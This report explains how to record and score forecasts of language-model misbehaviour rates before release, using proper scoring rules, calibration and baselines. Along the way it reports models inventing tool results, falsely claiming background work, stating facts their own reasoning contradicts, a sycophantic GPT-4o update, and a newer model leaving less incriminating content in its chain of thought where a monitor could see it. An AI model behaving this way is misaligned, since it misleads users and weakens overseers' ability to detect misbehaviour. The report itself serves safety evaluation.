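# Scoring expert predictions about AI behaviour against statistical baselines

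## What a scorable prediction about a model contains

Before releasing a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a company has to decide whether it is safe enough for the public. That decision rests partly on predictions. Someone on the safety team may expect the new model to deceive users less often than the old one, or fear that a change in training will make it flatter them. A prediction is scorable if its maker wrote it down before seeing the result, together with a rule for judging how right it was. Once a team has enough scorable predictions, it can measure how accurate its forecasters are and whether they do better than a simple statistical rule such as "the rate will stay where it was".

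The prediction "the new model will be more deceptive" is hard to score because it doesn't specify which kind of deception to count. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports counts of several kinds in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI released in March 2026, and for its predecessor, GPT-5.2. Replies that misstated a tool's output, or made up a result that no tool had returned, rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000. Replies in which the model falsely claimed to be working in the background fell from 16 to 8 per 100,000, and replies that presented uncertain information as certain barely changed, from 244 to 247. A safety team that had made this prediction the week before the release would have been right or wrong depending on which count it picked afterwards.

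A scorable version picks the count first:

> From day 7 to day 21 after release, 198 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.4 Thinking to ChatGPT users will misstate tool output or invent a tool result, according to a GPT-5 Thinking grader with the instructions on file.

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, recorded a forecast with this content, and the measured value of 207 came within five per cent of it. This was one of the best of their 20 forecasts. It came from a procedure staff had built that replays old conversations with the new model, so its accuracy is evidence about the procedure, not about anyone's personal judgement.

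### Evaluations, graders and rates

A model evaluation is a test in which somebody gives a model a set of inputs and examines its outputs. *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024), by the AI governance researcher Alan Chan, divides these tests into those for capabilities, such as whether a model can give useful instructions for building a weapon, and those for tendencies, such as whether it favours men when it rates job applications. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024), some people use "evaluation" only for tests of the model itself, while others include studies of a model in use and of its effects on users or society.

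Release, or deployment, is when the developer opens the model to users. From then on, users choose the inputs instead of testers, and they type things that no tester thought of.

A grader, either a person or a model, then labels which responses count as misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues drew on about 700,000 conversations for GPT-5.4 alone, far more than people could read, so they used another language model as the grader and gave it written instructions for each kind of misbehaviour. The misbehaviour rate is the share of responses in a stated population of conversations that a fixed grader with fixed instructions labels as a given kind of misbehaviour. A forecaster therefore predicts the grader's labels. If the grader misses half of the lies, a perfect forecast is half the true frequency of lying.

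### The forms a prediction can take

The simplest scorable prediction is a claim that will turn out true or false. For example, Williams and colleagues registered the claim that no new kind of misaligned behaviour (behaviour at odds with what the developer intends) would occur in ChatGPT traffic at or above roughly 3 in 100,000. Without that threshold, a single odd reply among millions would refute the claim. A probability also matters, because forecasters who are 95 per cent and 55 per cent sure would both answer "yes", and a manager deciding on a release would want to know how sure the forecaster is.

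Predictions of direction state whether a rate will rise or fall compared with the previous model. They suit release decisions but are hard to score reliably when the change is small. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the rate of unsafe answers about self-harm fell from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000. OpenAI's replay procedure had predicted a rise, so its prediction counts as wrong even though the difference is probably noise. Ties also need a scoring rule. On a set of deliberately hard prompts, neither model gave any unsafe answers about extremism. Williams and colleagues treated this as a prediction of no change and marked it wrong because the rate in real use had risen. For their main comparison, they kept only the categories whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

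With a predicted rate, one can also measure how far off the forecaster was. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a plain-language companion to the paper, gives the example of a behaviour that actually occurs 10 times in 100,000. Forecasts of 15 and 6.67 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5. Anyone who knows the old rate can also tell from a predicted rate which direction the forecaster expected, so a rate contains more information than a prediction of direction alone. A rate by itself doesn't show how sure the forecaster was.

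A forecaster can express uncertainty about a quantity by giving a range and a confidence level, as in "between 100 and 400 per 100,000, with 80 per cent confidence". The percentage is essential, because without it a forecaster could always be right by giving a range that covers every possible value. On the forecasting site Metaculus, people who set questions about quantities have to choose the range of values that forecasters may use. The site's *Question writing and submission guidelines* advise them to cover most possible outcomes rather than only the most likely ones, and to leave an end open if there is even a small chance that the value will fall beyond it.

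Finally, a forecaster can rank options, for example by predicting that of three candidate versions of a model, B will flatter users least, then A, then C. A team needs this kind of prediction when it chooses between changes to training. However, the ranking can be perfect even if all three versions are unacceptable. And if the company ships only B, nobody learns how A and C would have behaved with real users, so the team has to agree beforehand on a measurement to run on all three.

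### The record and its fields

The forecast about tool results is a useful model because nearly every field that a record needs has an entry.

| Field | Entry for the forecast about tool results |
|---|---|
| Model version | GPT-5.4 Thinking, as released in ChatGPT in March 2026 |
| Population of inputs | ChatGPT conversations of users who let OpenAI use their data for improving models; no traffic from staff, enterprise accounts, outside software or coding agents; no temporary chats or attached files |
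| Measurement | Share of sampled replies that misstate tool output or invent a tool result |
| Grader | GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort, with frozen instructions and sight of the model's reasoning |
| Time window | Day 7 to day 21 after release (12 to 26 March 2026) |
| Resolution criteria | Flagged replies divided by sampled replies, scored with a formula on file |
| Forecast | 198 per 100,000 |
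| What the forecasters had seen | GPT-5.4's replies to old GPT-5.2 conversations, and the rates of earlier models; not GPT-5.4's results in use |
| Date | First filed 6 March 2026, revised 20 April; the team first looked at the results on 21 April |
| Reasons | The behaviour appeared at this rate in the replayed conversations |

**Model version.** A prediction should specify the model version, because a product name can cover several. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic. On 27 April it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on 28 April it began to restore an earlier version. A prediction about "GPT-4o at the end of April" could therefore have referred to at least three different systems within a week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five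 major updates under the name GPT-4o since May 2024. Comparisons also need to specify the version of the older model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, gives figures for the latest versions of earlier models, which may differ from the figures published at launch. A forecaster who predicts "lower than GPT-5.4" should therefore record which GPT-5.4 figure is meant.

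**Population of inputs.** A scorable prediction states which inputs it covers, because error rates can differ by a factor of hundreds between populations. OpenAI keeps a set of hard test conversations built around cases that earlier models handled badly. On the harassment part of that set, GPT-5.4 gave an unsafe answer 21 per cent of the time. In ordinary traffic, the rate of harassment was 63 in 100,000 replies, about 330 times lower. OpenAI warns in its system cards that error rates on the hard set are not representative of average use. Two people who predict "about a fifth" and "well under a tenth of a per cent" may therefore agree about the model but have different inputs in mind. A prediction about "ordinary traffic" also needs to list its exclusions, because people who attach files or use the model through other companies' software may well ask for different things.

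**Measurement and grader.** GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for hate speech on the hard set, down from GPT-5.4's 0.943 (higher is better). OpenAI investigated and found that the drop came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. Anyone who had predicted "GPT-5.5 will get worse on hate" would have been marked correct because of a labelling error. *Best practices for question writing*, Parallel Forecast's guide to technical forecasting questions, calls such failures "spurious resolutions" and lists them beside ambiguity and underspecification.

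What the grader can see matters as much as its instructions. One of the categories in the OpenAI study, fabricated facts, covers replies that present something as true although the model's own chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before answering, indicates otherwise. A grader needs that text to apply the definition, so its count depends on what the model writes there. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's newest flagship is less likely than the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. A grader that relies on the chain of thought could therefore count fewer cases even if the behaviour had not changed. A record should also state which part of the system the rate describes. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated that graders would flag about 0.056 per cent of the model's replies for harassment.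 That estimate was for the model alone, and the company expected a lower rate in practice because other safeguards also affect what users see.

A scorable prediction states a **time window**, because misbehaviour rates drift while a model is in service, as users, events and system prompts change. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category, rates drifted more during one model's period of service than they changed from one model to the next, though the change of model mattered more for the categories that moved most. Without a window, a forecaster can wait for a week that fits the prediction. The prediction also states the sample size, because this limits how rare a behaviour can be measured. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, so a forecast about anything rarer cannot be distinguished from a forecast of zero.

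**Resolution criteria** are the written rules that fix in advance how a prediction will be judged true or false, or what number it will be compared with. The other fields mostly supply details for these criteria. Even people who bet money leave gaps in them. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat, grown from animal cells, at a menu price under $100. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear what "regularly sell" meant or what counted as a restaurant, and the two sides needed an arbiter to settle the question and tighten the wording after the fact.

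Metaculus's guidelines include a test, credited to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, of whether a genuine clairvoyant who could see the future could say definitely if the event in a question happened. Metaculus expects questions such as "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" to do poorly on this test, because nobody has fixed how to tell one goal from another. The remedy is to ask several narrower questions instead. The Astra system card makes both kinds of claim. A clairvoyant could not settle its headline claim that Astra is "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol, but could settle its narrower claim that Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects to qualitative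 claims about alignment that rest on counts from everyday tasks, and asks developers who mean "better on the evals" to say that.

Metaculus also asks for fall-back rules in case the data source disappears. For a prediction about a model, the likely problems are a postponed release, a change of grader halfway through the window, or a traffic sample much smaller than planned. Metaculus does not let authors resolve their own questions, and a safety team can follow the same rule by having someone other than the forecaster run the grader.

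The sycophantic GPT-4o update is an instructive real case of a forecast with no number. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had indicated that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The automated evaluations looked good, the small group of users in the trial liked the model, and the company went ahead, which it later called the wrong decision. Nobody can score this as a win for expert judgement over metrics, because the testers attached no probability or frequency to their unease. Some were more concerned about tone and style, none had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy that could have confirmed their unease. In its account, OpenAI also doesn't say how often testers had felt the same about an earlier update that caused no trouble. The warning deserved more attention than it got, but a single hit, picked out afterwards,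 is weak evidence about how reliable such feelings are.

A scorable prediction records what the forecaster had seen, and when. A person who knows only the old model's rate is attempting a different task from someone who has read a thousand of the new model's replies. If the second person has also seen a simulation's output and repeats it, a good score reflects the simulation's accuracy. Dates help show whether a forecaster could have already seen the outcome. Williams and colleagues filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, improved their procedure after the release, and filed new numbers on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team inspected the results. The later forecasts were outcome-blinded, meaning the outcome had already occurred but the forecasters had not seen it. Readers can distinguish them from the first forecasts only because both filings are dated. Filing such a record publicly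 is called preregistration.

**Reasons.** A prediction can be scored without reasons, which is presumably why people leave them out, but they are useful once the result is known. GPT-5.5's score on hate speech fell, but a forecaster who expected this because of a specific change in training was wrong about the cause, and only a written reason would reveal the mistake.

### Chan's prediction evaluations

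A good record makes one prediction checkable, and Chan proposes using such checks to formally test the people who predict. He argues that evaluations cover only a small part of the situations in which a model will be used, so a decision to release it depends on how well somebody understands how behaviour in tested cases carries over to untested ones. To test that understanding, he suggests prediction evaluations, in which someone predicts the results of model evaluations they have not seen and is graded against the actual results.

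His worked example, which follows, assumes a hypothetical licensing system in which developers need a regulator's approval before they release certain high-risk models.

1. The developer submits the model with its initial evaluations. From these the regulator builds a separate set of test evaluations, on the same category of task but with a wider variety of inputs.
2. The regulator puts the developer's staff in a controlled, monitored setting where they cannot run the test evaluations on the model.
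3. They receive a detailed description of the tests.
4. For each test they predict whether the model will succeed, yes or no, and hand in their answers.
5. The regulator or the developer runs the tests, and the regulator compares the answers with what the model did. If the developer runs them, somebody has to make sure that it does not adjust the results to fit its predictions.

The choice of test evaluations largely determines what a good score means. Chan suggests that if the initial tests concern one set of chemical weapons, the hidden tests could concern a different set. They could also give the model other tools, such as web search, because users will do so after release. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains why the hidden tests need to differ. Results on one set of tasks support statistical predictions about further tasks from the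 same set, but it is unclear how far a capability shown in one context carries over to another. If the hidden tests came from the same set as the initial ones, a developer could pass by repeating its earlier success rate.

Chan lists several ways to restrict the predictor. The administrator can limit what the predictor knows by describing the hidden tests only at a high level, describing only some of them, or sharing fewer of the initial results. It can also limit what the predictor does by restricting contact with the model, time, or computing power. Chan adds that the limits must not be so tight that nobody could predict even a well-understood model. He leaves open exactly where to set them, and this seems to me the hardest part of the design.

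Chan treats accuracy close to 50 per cent on yes-or-no questions as a sign of poor understanding. The regulator might then ask for more evaluations, demand stricter monitoring, or block the release until the developer does better. But 50 per cent is too low a bar when most of the answers are the same. If the model fails nine tests in ten, a developer who predicts failure every time scores 90 per cent without showing any insight. Chan also suggests giving the same questions to a control group who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and how much computation was used to train it. This handles the problem better, because the control group would also guess that the model mostly fails, and the developer would have to beat them.

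A baseline is a simple statistical forecast, fixed in advance, to compare with the expert's forecast. Skill is how much better a forecaster scores than a stated baseline on the same questions. For misbehaviour rates, the obvious choice is the previous-rate baseline, which predicts that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the one before it. For invented tool results, this baseline would have predicted a rate of 65 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, too low by a factor of three, while OpenAI's replay procedure was almost exact. For concealed uncertainty, the baseline would have been almost exactly right at 244 per 100,000, while the procedure predicted 339.

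Chan is unsure whether prediction evaluations are worth the effort. A developer who doubts that its tests generalise could run a wider range of tests instead of making predictions. If the model also does well on the additional tests, Chan concedes, the developer might be justified in trusting it even though some individual results were surprising.

The reply is that additional tests would still leave most cases untested, because real conditions vary too much for anyone to test every case. A test result informs us about the case tested, whereas a record of accurate predictions made before the results were in is evidence about the predictor, whose understanding everyone has to rely on for cases that nobody has run. The two options also compete less than the objection suggests, since a prediction evaluation includes running the additional tests. It also requires predictors to write down their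 answers first, without access to the tests. The reply's weak point is that a team might predict the hidden tests well and still misjudge real users. Williams and colleagues, who cite Chan's article, avoided this problem by comparing their forecasts with the deployment itself, but they learned the answer only after the model was out.

Chan's second doubt, which is harder to answer by argument, is that accuracy may vary too little between forecasters or between models to be worth measuring case by case. If almost nobody can predict evaluation results well, he writes, that would be worth learning once, but there would then be much less reason to keep testing individual developers. He also asks how a regulator should treat errors that understate a danger. He recommends starting modestly, with teams that already run evaluations recording their predictions beforehand, internally and with little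 at stake, and varying the time and information each predictor gets.

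## Scoring rules for probabilities, rates and ranges

Chan's regulator would count how many of a developer's yes-or-no answers were right. Such a count ignores stated probabilities and cannot handle a rate such as "198 per 100,000". A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Here the number is always a loss, so lower is better, although some authors flip the sign and count rewards. The choice of formula affects which forecaster scores best. It also affects what forecasters say, because people who know how they will be scored have a reason to adjust their forecasts.

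### Scoring a single probability

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the two best-known scores for yes-or-no events to Brier (1950) and Good (1952). Let p be the stated probability that an event will happen, and let y be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't.

> Brier score = (p − y)²
>
> Log score = −ln p if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

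Suppose a safety researcher makes three forecasts about a new model (all three are invented).

| Claim | Stated probability | Outcome | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented tool results will become more common | 0.90 | Happened | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Unsafe answers about self-harm will become more common | 0.60 | Did not happen | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| A new kind of misbehaviour will turn up | 0.05 | Happened | 0.90 | 3.00 |
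| Average | | | 0.42 | 1.34 |

Someone who said 50 per cent every time would have averaged 0.25 on the Brier score and 0.69 on the log score. The researcher did worse on both, mostly because of the third forecast. The log score penalises near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong more heavily than the Brier score does. If the researcher had given the third claim a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.05, its Brier score would have risen only from 0.90 to just under the maximum of 1.00, while its log score, which has no maximum, would have risen from 3.0 to 6.9.

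Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they believe. For the Brier score the proof takes a few lines. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p. The Brier score she should expect is

> q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She cannot change q(1 − q), which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The other term, (p − q)², is zero if she states q and positive if she states anything else. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) calls this term the divergence. This report calls it the excess loss, meaning how much worse a forecast does on average than the true probability would have done. The log score also has its lowest expected value at p = q. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) calls a rule proper if no other statement has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly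 proper if every other statement has a worse one. The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper.

Other formulas that look reasonable fail this test. One is the plain distance between p and y. A forecaster who is 70 per cent sure of an event expects a distance of 0.42 if she says so and only 0.30 if she claims to be certain, so she can improve her expected score by exaggerating. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, find the same fault in the linear score, which is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Accuracy, which counts right answers as Chan's regulator would, isn't strictly proper either, because 51 per cent and 99 per cent both count as "yes". Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, recommend it only as a sanity check. They write about AI systems that forecast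 world events, but their arithmetic applies equally to human forecasters.

Proper scores differ in how heavily they penalise different errors. Gneiting and Raftery, following work by Schervish, describe the difference in terms of decisions. For example, a manager might hold back a release if the probability of some harm exceeds a threshold, which depends on how bad a needless delay would be compared with a harmful release. The Brier score adds up the losses from the forecaster's errors over all possible thresholds, weighting each equally. The log score gives a threshold t the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 2 per cent counts about 13 times as much as one of 50 per cent. A team that would hold back a release over a 2 per cent chance of serious harm therefore has a reason to prefer the log score.

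A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts on average, but a prize for the best score can remove that incentive. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who chose his answers to maximise his chance of winning instead of making each one as accurate as possible. In their toy example, a hidden coin toss decides whether every coin in a long series has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of landing heads. The honest forecast for each coin is 50 per cent, which gives a log score of 0.69 per toss, where lower is better. A gambler who says two-thirds throughout scores 0.64 if the coins favour heads and 0.87 if they favour tails. The honest forecast has the better average score, but if a second gambler says one-third throughout, one of the two gamblers will almost always beat the honest forecaster in a long series. Predictions about a single model can have the same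 structure, since one hidden fact, such as whether a change in training worked, may settle many of them at once. Rewarding only a team's top scorer would then encourage forecasters to gamble on that fact.

### Calibration and telling cases apart

An average score doesn't show what a forecaster is bad at. One possible fault is poor calibration. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time, and so on for other probabilities. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much, as Paleka and colleagues show with an imaginary conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become Pope. A forecaster who knows nothing about the candidates can give each of them 1 per cent and be perfectly calibrated, because one in 100 of these forecasts comes true. A better-informed forecaster gives 10 per cent to each of five favourites, including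 the eventual winner, and about 0.5 per cent to each of the rest. These forecasts are more useful but worse calibrated, because one of the five favourites wins, which is 20 per cent of them rather than 10, and none of the other cardinals do.

A decomposition that Murphy published in 1973 separates the two qualities. It groups together all forecasts that state the same probability. If group k contains nₖ of the N forecasts, states the probability pₖ and sees the event happen with frequency fₖ, and if f is the frequency over all forecasts, then

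> average Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − pₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − f)² + f(1 − f)

The first sum measures miscalibration and worsens the score. The second measures how well the forecaster tells likely cases from unlikely ones, and its minus sign means it improves the score. Statisticians call this second sum "resolution", which is unrelated to a question's resolution criteria. The last term depends only on how often the event happened. The terms for the two conclave forecasters are as follows.

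| | 1 per cent for everyone | Five favourites |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Telling cases apart (subtracted) | 0 | 0.0019 |
| Uncertainty of the outcome | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Average Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |

The informed forecaster loses a little on calibration but gains almost four times as much by telling the cardinals apart. The advantage is stronger under the log score, which falls from 0.056 to 0.032.

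The decomposition can be read as differences between Brier scores, which is how Siegert derives it in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*. If we replace every stated probability with the frequency observed in its group, the Brier score improves by the miscalibration term. The remaining advantage over someone who always states the overall frequency is the ability to tell cases apart. The same subtraction works with other scores, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that proper scores in general split into these components.

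The distinction matters to a team because only miscalibration is easy to repair. Zhu and Ebert, writing about checking weather forecasts, point out that statistical correction can fix miscalibration but cannot improve the ability to tell cases apart. If a researcher's "90 per cent" has come true 70 per cent of the time over a long record, her manager can read it as 70 per cent. But no correction can identify which models are more likely to get worse if she gives them all the same probability.

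Such corrections need a long record, and a safety team may have only a few dozen forecasts. If all 20 of a team's forecasts state different probabilities, every group contains one forecast, and every observed frequency is 0 or 1. Replacing the forecasts with these frequencies would produce a perfect score, so the forecaster would look badly calibrated but excellent at telling cases apart, regardless of the probabilities she gave. Grouping nearby probabilities helps, but Siegert notes that the three terms then no longer add up exactly to the original score. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score* finds that a decomposition computed from a sample overstates how much recalibration could improve the score. With 20 forecasts, the average score is more dependable than the three terms.

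### Scoring a predicted rate

A predicted rate of 198 per 100,000 amounts to giving each reply a probability of 0.00198 of being flagged by the grader. One can therefore apply the log score to every reply in the sample and take the average. If the grader flags K of N replies and the predicted rate is p, the result is

> −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

This is the binomial negative log-likelihood per reply, which Williams and colleagues chose for their preregistered comparisons. It is proper, which means that on average it is lowest when the predicted rate is the true rate.

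Squared error would also be proper, but for rare behaviours it hardly separates good forecasts from bad ones. Suppose the true rate is 20 per 100,000. One forecaster predicts 1 and another predicts 39, so both are off by 19 and have the same excess squared error. Averaged over individual replies, their Brier scores would be only about 0.02 per cent higher than that of a forecaster who knew the true rate.

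The two forecasts have very different log losses. For rare events with true rate r and forecast s, both per 100,000, the excess log loss per 100,000 replies is very nearly r ln(r/s) + s − r. With a true rate of 20, the forecast of 1 gives 20 ln 20 + 1 − 20, or 40.9, and the forecast of 39 gives 5.6, about a seventh as much. The difference arises because the first forecast was too low by a factor of 20, while the second was too high by less than a factor of two.

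| Forecast per 100,000 (true rate 20) | Squared distance from the true rate | Excess log loss per 100,000 replies | Wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | 40.9 | 20 |
| 10 | 100 | 3.9 | 2 |
| 39 | 361 | 5.6 | 1.95 |
| 40 | 400 | 6.1 | 2 |

The forecasts of 10 and 40 are each wrong by a factor of two, but 40 receives a larger log loss. A safety team would probably rank them the other way round, because a forecast of 10 understates the misbehaviour by half and might lead the team to approve a bad release, whereas a forecast of 40 might only cause a needless delay. A proper rule guarantees that a forecaster who believes 20 gets the best expected score by reporting 20, but it does not account for the harm of missing a danger.

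This bears on Chan's question of how a regulator should treat errors that understate a danger. One option is to use an asymmetric scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery cite Winkler's call for such rules and show how to construct proper ones. The other is to keep the same score and make the decision more cautious, for example by lowering the threshold rate that stops a release. The second option seems cleaner because the forecaster only has to be accurate, and the people responsible for the release can argue openly about how much risk to accept.

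**Forecasts of zero.** Log loss can become infinite when a forecast comes from counting. Suppose staff check 100,000 simulated replies, find no case of some behaviour, and predict a rate of zero. If the released model then produces a single case, the formula contains −ln 0, and the average loss is infinite however accurate the forecasts are in other categories. An infinite loss is defensible when a forecaster has declared an event impossible, but a count of zero usually means only that the sample was too small to contain a case.

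Williams and colleagues avoid this with Jeffreys smoothing, which turns K cases in N replies into the rate

> (K + ½) / (N + 1)

Jeffreys smoothing adds half a case and half a non-case to the sample. The result is the Bayesian posterior mean of the rate under Jeffreys' prior, a standard starting assumption. The older Laplace smoothing, (K + 1)/(N + 2), adds twice as much. With 20 cases in 100,000 replies, Jeffreys smoothing raises the estimate only slightly, to 20.5 per 100,000. With no cases, it gives 0.5 per 100,000. If the true rate is 20 per 100,000, that forecast has an excess loss of about 54, which is large but finite.

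Smoothing cannot replace a large sample. If a search finds no cases in 1,000 replies, smoothing produces a forecast of about 50 per 100,000. This is a hundred times higher than the forecast from a search that finds no cases in 100,000 replies. A record that contains a smoothed zero therefore needs the sample size next to it.

**Errors as factors.** The log loss is hard to explain to a manager, and a factor is easy. Williams and colleagues define the symmetric multiplicative error of two rates r₁ and r₂ as

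> max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁)

A perfect forecast has an error of 1. Unlike log loss, this measure gives rare and common behaviours equal weight. Predicting twice the true rate adds about 0.6 to the log loss if the true rate is 2 per 100,000, and about 61 if it is 200, so the average log loss across categories mostly reflects the common ones. However, a factor doesn't show how many replies are involved. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the rate of extremist content rose by a factor of about 18, from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000, and harassment rose by a factor of only 2.2, from 32 to 70. But harassment accounted for about 20 times as many additional bad replies.

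The multiplicative error is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a rate will stay at 10 per 100,000 and a 20 per cent chance that a change in training will push it up to 160. Her probability that a randomly chosen reply will be flagged is then 40 per 100,000, and stating that figure gives her the best expected log loss. But under the multiplicative error, if she states 40, she will be wrong by a factor of four either way. If she states 20, she will be wrong by a factor of two with 80 per cent probability and by a factor of eight otherwise, an average of 3.2. She can therefore improve her expected score by halving her forecast, which understates the risk from the unlikely bad case. Williams and colleagues use factors in most of their descriptions because they care about large proportional misses, but they left them out of their hypothesis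 tests because they consider the measure poorly suited to testing.

Even with familiar error measures, the best number to report depends on which one is used. Lecture slides from CUSO, an association of universities in western Switzerland, pair squared error with the mean of a forecaster's beliefs and absolute error with the median. A forecaster whose beliefs have a mean of 40 and a median of 10 should therefore state 40 under squared error and 10 under absolute error. If a team asks for "your best guess" without naming the score, people with identical beliefs may give answers that differ by a factor of four.

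### Scoring a range

A forecaster who expects either 10 or 160 can convey that far better with a range than with one number. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) applies the idea of propriety to ranges: a forecaster should do best by giving the range that she really believes has the requested chance of containing the true value. Checking only whether the value fell inside would fail this test, since an enormous range would always win. Gneiting and Raftery's interval score charges for width as well. In its usual form, which is a rescaling of theirs, it is

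> width of the range + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside it

where α is the probability left outside the range. For an 80 per cent range, α is 0.2, so each unit of distance outside costs 10. Suppose that one forecaster gives 100 to 400 per 100,000 and another gives 150 to 250, both with 80 per cent confidence. If the measured rate is 207, they score 300 and 100, and the narrower range wins. If it is 290, the first still scores 300, and the second scores 100 + 10 × 40 = 500.

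The penalty of 10 gives forecasters a reason to report their ranges honestly. Raising the upper end by one unit always worsens the score by one point, but it avoids ten points of penalty if the outcome lies above the range. This improves the expected score as long as the forecaster thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance of an outcome above the upper end. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the best range leaves a 10 per cent chance of an outcome on each side.

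Gneiting and Raftery tested the interval score, where lower is better, in a simulation of three methods that each produced 100,000 ranges at the 95 per cent level. All three methods' ranges contained the outcome about 95 per cent of the time, so they could not be ranked by coverage. Ranking them by width would have favoured a method whose ranges averaged 3.79 units but shrank to a single point exactly when the outcome was most uncertain. That method scored 5.2, behind the 4.8 of a method whose ranges followed the true uncertainty and averaged 4.00 units. The third method's ranges ignored current conditions, averaged 5.45 units and scored 7.9.

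The interval score has the same units as the rate, so misses on common behaviours again dominate an average over categories. A team can avoid this by taking logarithms of the range's endpoints and the outcome before scoring, which makes a range of 10 to 40 as wide as one of 100 to 400. Gneiting and Raftery's theorem shows that the score stays proper under any transformation that preserves order, including this one. Rates of zero need smoothing before this step because zero has no logarithm.

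A release decision may depend only on the upper end of the range, as in "I am 95 per cent sure that the rate will stay below 300". The quantile score handles such limits. If the outcome falls below the stated limit, the penalty is 0.05 per unit of distance, and if it exceeds the limit, the penalty is 0.95 per unit, 19 times as much. Asking for a 95 per cent limit therefore builds in the caution that the log loss lacks, and forecasters still minimise their expected penalty by reporting the limit they believe. Forecasts that give a complete probability distribution can be scored with the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for the claims "the rate will be at most x" over every possible x. For a forecast of one number, it equals the absolute error.

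### Averages over rare and common events

Serious misbehaviour is usually rare, and an average Brier score can hide how well a forecaster predicts rare events. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with 100 questions, half about events with even odds and half about rare events that happen 5 per cent of the time. A forecaster who always states the correct base rate b can expect a Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 on the even questions and 0.0475 on the rare ones.

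Suppose one forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly and states the base rate for the even questions. Her average score is (0.25 + 0)/2 = 0.125. Another states the base rate for the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the even questions. His average is (0.15 + 0.0475)/2, or about 0.10, so he wins. Base-rate forecasts already score so well on rare events that perfect forecasts can improve on them only slightly. If the rare questions are about dangerous failures and the others about tone, the forecaster with the better score is the wrong person to consult before a release.

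The log score narrows the gap but does not close it. If the second forecaster gets his 0.15 by being 82 per cent sure on every even question and right 82 per cent of the time, his average log score is 0.338, against 0.347 for the forecaster with perfect foresight. Averaging the two kinds of question separately and showing both results is a more reliable remedy.

The log score is also especially sensitive to mistakes in the recorded outcomes. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.1 per cent gets a loss of 6.9 if it doesn't happen but is recorded as having happened. Paleka and colleagues calculate what forecasters should do when a fixed share of outcomes is recorded wrongly and the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 5 per cent of outcomes wrong, a forecaster who knows every true probability gets a better log score by never going below about 9 per cent or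 above about 91 per cent. They cite error rates of 1 to 5 per cent for a set of questions whose outcomes an automated search tool had checked. The score remains proper for the recorded label, so a forecaster who understands the grader's mistakes can allow for them, but one who predicts the model's true behaviour will lose points.

Paleka and colleagues advise reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration, because each can mislead. The Brier score limits the damage from one wrong label but gives too little credit for foresight about rare events. The log score gives rare events more weight, but a single confident miss or labelling error can dominate it. Calibration reveals systematic overconfidence, but a forecaster can achieve it by repeating the base rate. Differences between the measures are also informative. A forecaster who leads on the Brier score but trails on the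 log score was probably far too confident on a few questions, which a team can look up in its records. If a forecaster leads on all the measures, Paleka and colleagues want to know how much information she adds to what others already knew, and suggest profits on a prediction market as one measure. Few safety teams have a market in their own predictions, so the practical substitute is to measure skill against a simple baseline.

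## Simple statistical baselines and how to test against them

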